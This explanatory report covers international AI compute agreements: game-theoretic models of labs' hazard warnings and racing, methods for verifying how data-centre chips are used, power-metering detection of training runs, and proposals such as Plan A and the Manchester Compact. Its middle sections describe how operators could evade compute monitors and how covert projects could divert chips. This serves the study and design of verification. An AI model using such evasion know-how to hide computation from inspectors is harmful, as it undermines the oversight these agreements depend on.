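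Advanced laboratories lose the most when a warning prompts a rival to speed up, so they stay silent more often. As an invented example, suppose 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 40% likely to be advanced. A faster rival lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and a less advanced one's by 1. Sending a warning raises the sender's payoff by 2.3, and preparing it lowers that payoff by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.

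In equilibrium, advanced laboratories report 8% of their dangerous findings and the others report 18%. A warning therefore has exactly a 40% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 3.45, the reporting rates rise to 12% and 27%, but the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings. A warning still has a 40% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, so an official who looked only at who was reporting would not notice that the rival was speeding up more often.

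Even so, if the laboratory sends warnings only to prevent accidents, they reduce the overall risk, because it would stay silent if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning would prevent. A subsidy can remove this safeguard by giving the laboratory another reason to warn. Ding also finds that adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a rival speeds up after a public warning. An AI agreement could use such a channel to report a hazard to the people who need to fix it without telling every competitor.

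### When news about stopping does harm

Some danger remains even when firms learn about a rival's compliance but not its capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that learn only whether the other has stopped developing. Each would like to stop if the other does, but fears that its rival is a type that never will. Stopping is permanent, and news of it arrives after a random delay.

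The table uses the paper's example, with time in years. Each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas, are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Average delay before news arrives | Stop together on a set date | Keep going until news that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever | What can happen |
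|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Willing firms stop together, or both race |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Permanent racing is no longer certain |

With a four-year delay, a willing firm would rather stop on the set date than wait that long for news. With a one-year delay, each firm prefers to let the other stop first and then follow, so neither stops. With a six-month delay, a firm can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

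Better information about compliance therefore reduces restraint at first and then helps to restore some of it. With a six-month delay, the paper's upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is still about 90%, and even instant news lowers it only to about 30%.

The dip also depends on very low trust. In this example, it occurs only if each firm sees a chance of about 7% to 12% that its rival is willing to stop. Above that range, willing firms can stop at any speed of detection. The firms in this model also cannot restart a paused programme, but governments could. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could help firms stop earlier, as it does in Gan's model of a pause.

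## What compute monitoring can detect today

If the United States and China signed a compute agreement today, inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, but they could not reliably tell what those chips were computing. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get round the hardware until engineers have built and tested much more of it.

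The three reports are less independent than they look, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each helped to write two of them.

### What each method covers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, and a method that is excellent for one can be useless for another. A government has to confirm that its rival's models came from the computations it declared, that those models meet the agreed rules, that the rival has accounted for all the computing at its known data centres, and that it has no large hidden data centres.

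| Method | What it covers | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | The number and location of declared chips | What the chips compute, and undeclared chips | Could start now if governments allow access |
| Security features in chips | What each chip runs, in the most detail | Chips without secure features | Partly available, but new features would take years |
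| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Sites without taps | Pilot stage |
| Sensors such as power meters | The overall pattern and amount of activity | The details of a computation, and sites without sensors | Tested mainly in simulation |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Violations by a few loyal people | Could start now |
| Intelligence agencies | Possibly anything, including hidden sites | Most details of what chips compute | In use, with unknown effectiveness |

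In the simplest method, inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because so few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats compute as one of the most promising things to verify.

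Inspectors could use chip accounting to find out what the chips are doing. The operator keeps a register of every chip's work, and inspectors re-run a random sample of the recorded jobs on computers that both governments trust. If the results match, the register is probably accurate, and inspectors can add up the chip-hours it leaves unexplained. The site passes if those hours are too few for a forbidden run.

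The share of a site's computing that inspectors must account for depends on the limit on training runs. If Nvidia's H100 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 of these chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours every 30 days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's work each month, or more than 99% over a year. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the site would need almost eight years to reach it, so inspectors could monitor it much less closely.

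Sampling the recorded jobs is easy. If 10% of them are false, all jobs are the same size, and a false one always fails when inspectors re-run it, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. It is much harder to build a data centre for these checks that neither government could use to steal the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues also list recognising false records designed to pass the checks as an unsolved problem.

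### Hardware and people

Security features in the chips could produce these records automatically. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments might have to replace insecure ones. New features would take several years to reach much of the world's chip stock. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

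They put more hope in devices outside the chip, such as equipment that records network traffic. These devices can use older and simpler technology, so rival governments could inspect them or even make them together. Harack and colleagues think they could be built and installed in as little as several months with focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow almost two years just to design and test one version, a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip.

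Scher and Thiergart also favour a measure that prevents violations instead of detecting them. Engineers would limit how much data could pass between small groups of chips (for example, 128 per group). A data centre could still run models that answer users' questions, but its chips could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but not to its code.

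Engineers have begun to build some of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot in which the firm is fitting network taps to one rack of Nvidia H200 chips so it can recompute their work. That pilot is still far short of what a treaty would need. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

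Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that somebody does is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 do. Baker and colleagues think a full programme of this kind could in principle verify compliance without other methods, while Harack and colleagues consider it too unreliable to be the main support for an agreement.

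Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other government's permission. Harack and colleagues expect the agencies to learn about a rival's chip and power infrastructure in broad terms, but not the details of all its computations. The agencies' evidence is also hard to share, because publishing it could expose a source. IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own ways of monitoring compute.

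### Detecting training from electricity use

Power metering has the best quantitative results of any method. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. Kimpson and colleagues look for this pattern in readings from a meter that the inspectors own and the operator cannot alter.

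The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a changing tone. Their program divides the recording into short overlapping pieces, measures which frequencies stand out in each, and finds the strongest path through these frequencies that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. If that path is strong enough, the program raises an alarm.

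The researchers had no readings from a real AI data centre, so they simulated one. For each test, they made 400 five-minute recordings. Small training jobs used a tenth of the site's peak power in every recording. The remaining capacity went to a large training run in 200 of the recordings and to serving a finished model to users in the other 200.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the program had a hit rate of at least 96% against an operator who did not try to hide. The hit rate of a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% as the rhythm began to drift. The inspectors would need only a modest meter, but it would have to take at least two readings a second, because the hit rate was 33% at one reading a second.

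Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run, most of which had little effect on the program. The strongest evasion they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But a frontier run lasts weeks or months, so they also tested whether inspectors could detect it by combining the evidence from many recordings.

Of 200 simulated day-long runs that used this evasion, the combined test detected 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would have helped little, because the evidence was not growing for 25 of the runs that escaped detection. Against a slightly weaker evasion, the test detected every run within six hours.

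The combined test also produces far fewer false alarms than judging each five-minute recording separately. Kimpson and colleagues designed it to keep the false alarm rate at 0.1% for the entire observation period, however long it lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it gave three false alarms.

With a detection rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 870. If a government thought there was a 1% chance of forbidden training at a site, an alarm would raise its estimate to about 90%. Most alarms from such a system would be true even if violations were rare, unlike alarms from the detectors in O'Neill's examples.

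In a test on a real chip, the strongest evasion required 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard, or 81% more after careful tuning. At 93%, a run that would normally take 30 days would take about 58 on the same chips. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

All the detection rates come from simulated data. Published measurements support the model of training, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the model of ordinary use themselves. Real equipment may also produce periodic signals unrelated to training. On one chip the researchers measured, the power-management system produced a signal that could trigger false alarms. Inspectors would need to adjust the detector for each site, using recordings known to contain no training.

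The meter also cannot measure the size of a training run. If an agreement banned all training at a site, an alarm would be strong evidence of a violation. But Scher and colleagues would allow smaller runs, and a permitted run could set off the same alarm as a forbidden one. Inspectors would have to examine the operator's records or the computers to tell them apart.

### A good meter in the wrong building

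These hit rates apply only to sites with a meter. Let c be the share of a country's chips that inspectors monitor, h the hit rate at monitored sites and u the chance of discovering a violation anywhere else. If a violation is equally likely to use any of the chips, the chance of detecting it is

c × h + (1 − c) × u

But if a cheat chooses an unmonitored site, as Iraq chose undeclared nuclear material, the chance is simply u, however high h is.

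Wider coverage still helps because it leaves fewer chips for a secret project. The table is based on a hypothetical country that has 2 million chips that perform like the H100 and secretly begins a run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors detect 87% of violations at monitored sites, and foreign intelligence has a 10% chance of finding a hidden project in any 30 days. All of these numbers except the 87% are invented.

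| Share of chips monitored | Chips left unmonitored | Time a hidden run takes | Chance of detection if the run uses chips at random | Chance of detection if the run uses unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,700,000 | 1.7 days | 14% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 44% | 1% |
| 90% | 200,000 | 14 days | 79% | 5% |
| 98.5% | 30,000 | 96 days | 86% | 29% |

Raising coverage from 90% to 98.5% makes a hidden run take almost seven times as long, which gives intelligence agencies much more time to find it, although the gain in the fourth column looks small. Even then, the chance of detection is slightly below the 32% that Gan's model requires for deterrence at the start of a pause. If inspectors instead replaced the meters with perfect ones, the last column would not change.

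The table probably understates the chance of detection in its upper rows, because a hidden project with a million chips would be easier to find than one with 30,000. But it also assumes that intelligence agencies are equally good at finding every kind of site, and a government would choose the kind that is hardest to find.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a member of the Plan A team, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. That would be about 101,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. If these chips performed like H100s, they could pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours but would need more than nine months to pass 10^27. Diverting 0.5% could therefore make a strict agreement unworkable, even if a looser one could tolerate it.

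An agreement also needs higher coverage as the world builds more chips. If the total grew tenfold, governments would have to account for 99.95% of it to limit a hidden project to the same 101,000 chips. If coverage stayed at 99.5%, a hidden project could be ten times as large.

### When the work moves abroad

American export controls show how computing can fall outside a rule without anyone hiding it. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, including China. These restrictions governed where the chips went but not who used them. Chinese laboratories could therefore use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, as The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

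On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. If so, counting only the chips inside China would have badly underestimated what Moonshot could do.

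The United States imposed these controls and China never agreed to them, so Chinese companies that used chips abroad were not breaking a promise. The case shows only that computing moves when a rule covers some places and not others. It is not evidence that monitoring makes governments more likely to cheat. An agreement with China could bind Chinese companies wherever they worked, and China would have a reason to help enforce it if it wanted the same from the United States.

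Rented chips are easier to trace than a secret data centre because the owner knows who is paying. An agreement could require cloud companies to report large customers, but this would work only if the countries hosting the data centres cooperated. The new rule took effect too recently to tell whether the work will move again. IFP wants Congress and the export-control bureau to close the remaining gaps in the chip controls.

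### Proposals in December 2026

The proposal with the most visible government support contains no compute limit. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during the country's 2027 G20 presidency. Its four aims are that people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

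The independent experts are the closest thing in the plan to verification, but they would examine companies' safety practices, not count chips or look for secret training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this effort ahead of its own AI legislation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the effort.

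In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also made voluntary pledges by signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. The pledges followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Because the pledges come from companies, they do not give one state a way to check another.

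Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is much closer to a compute agreement. Its members would track AI chips and check how they were used. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They still think it is worth pursuing because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

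Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, is the most detailed of these proposals. Under it, the United States and China would each know where the other's chips were and would monitor how data centres used them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the chip rules might raise prices by a few percent. The cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, which would offset a 3% increase in about a month.

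Plan A would also make much AI research public, which would help outsiders judge whether systems were safe. But covert projects could read the research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that with full research transparency, 38% of all AI progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form. With the strictest security, only 7% would leak, but the wider world would get almost none of the information it needed to make safety decisions. A more open agreement therefore has to keep hidden compute smaller, because leaked research lets each hidden chip do more.

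In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A needs declarations and new equipment for about 99% of the world's AI compute, although by the plan's own assessment many of the essential systems do not exist. Friedman also argues that each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying.

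Friedman's other objection is that monitoring can show that a state has broken its promise, but cannot give either state a reason to keep the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. This would remain true even if every sensor worked. The Plan A team's estimates lend the objection some support. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20%, and the risk that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens at 50%.
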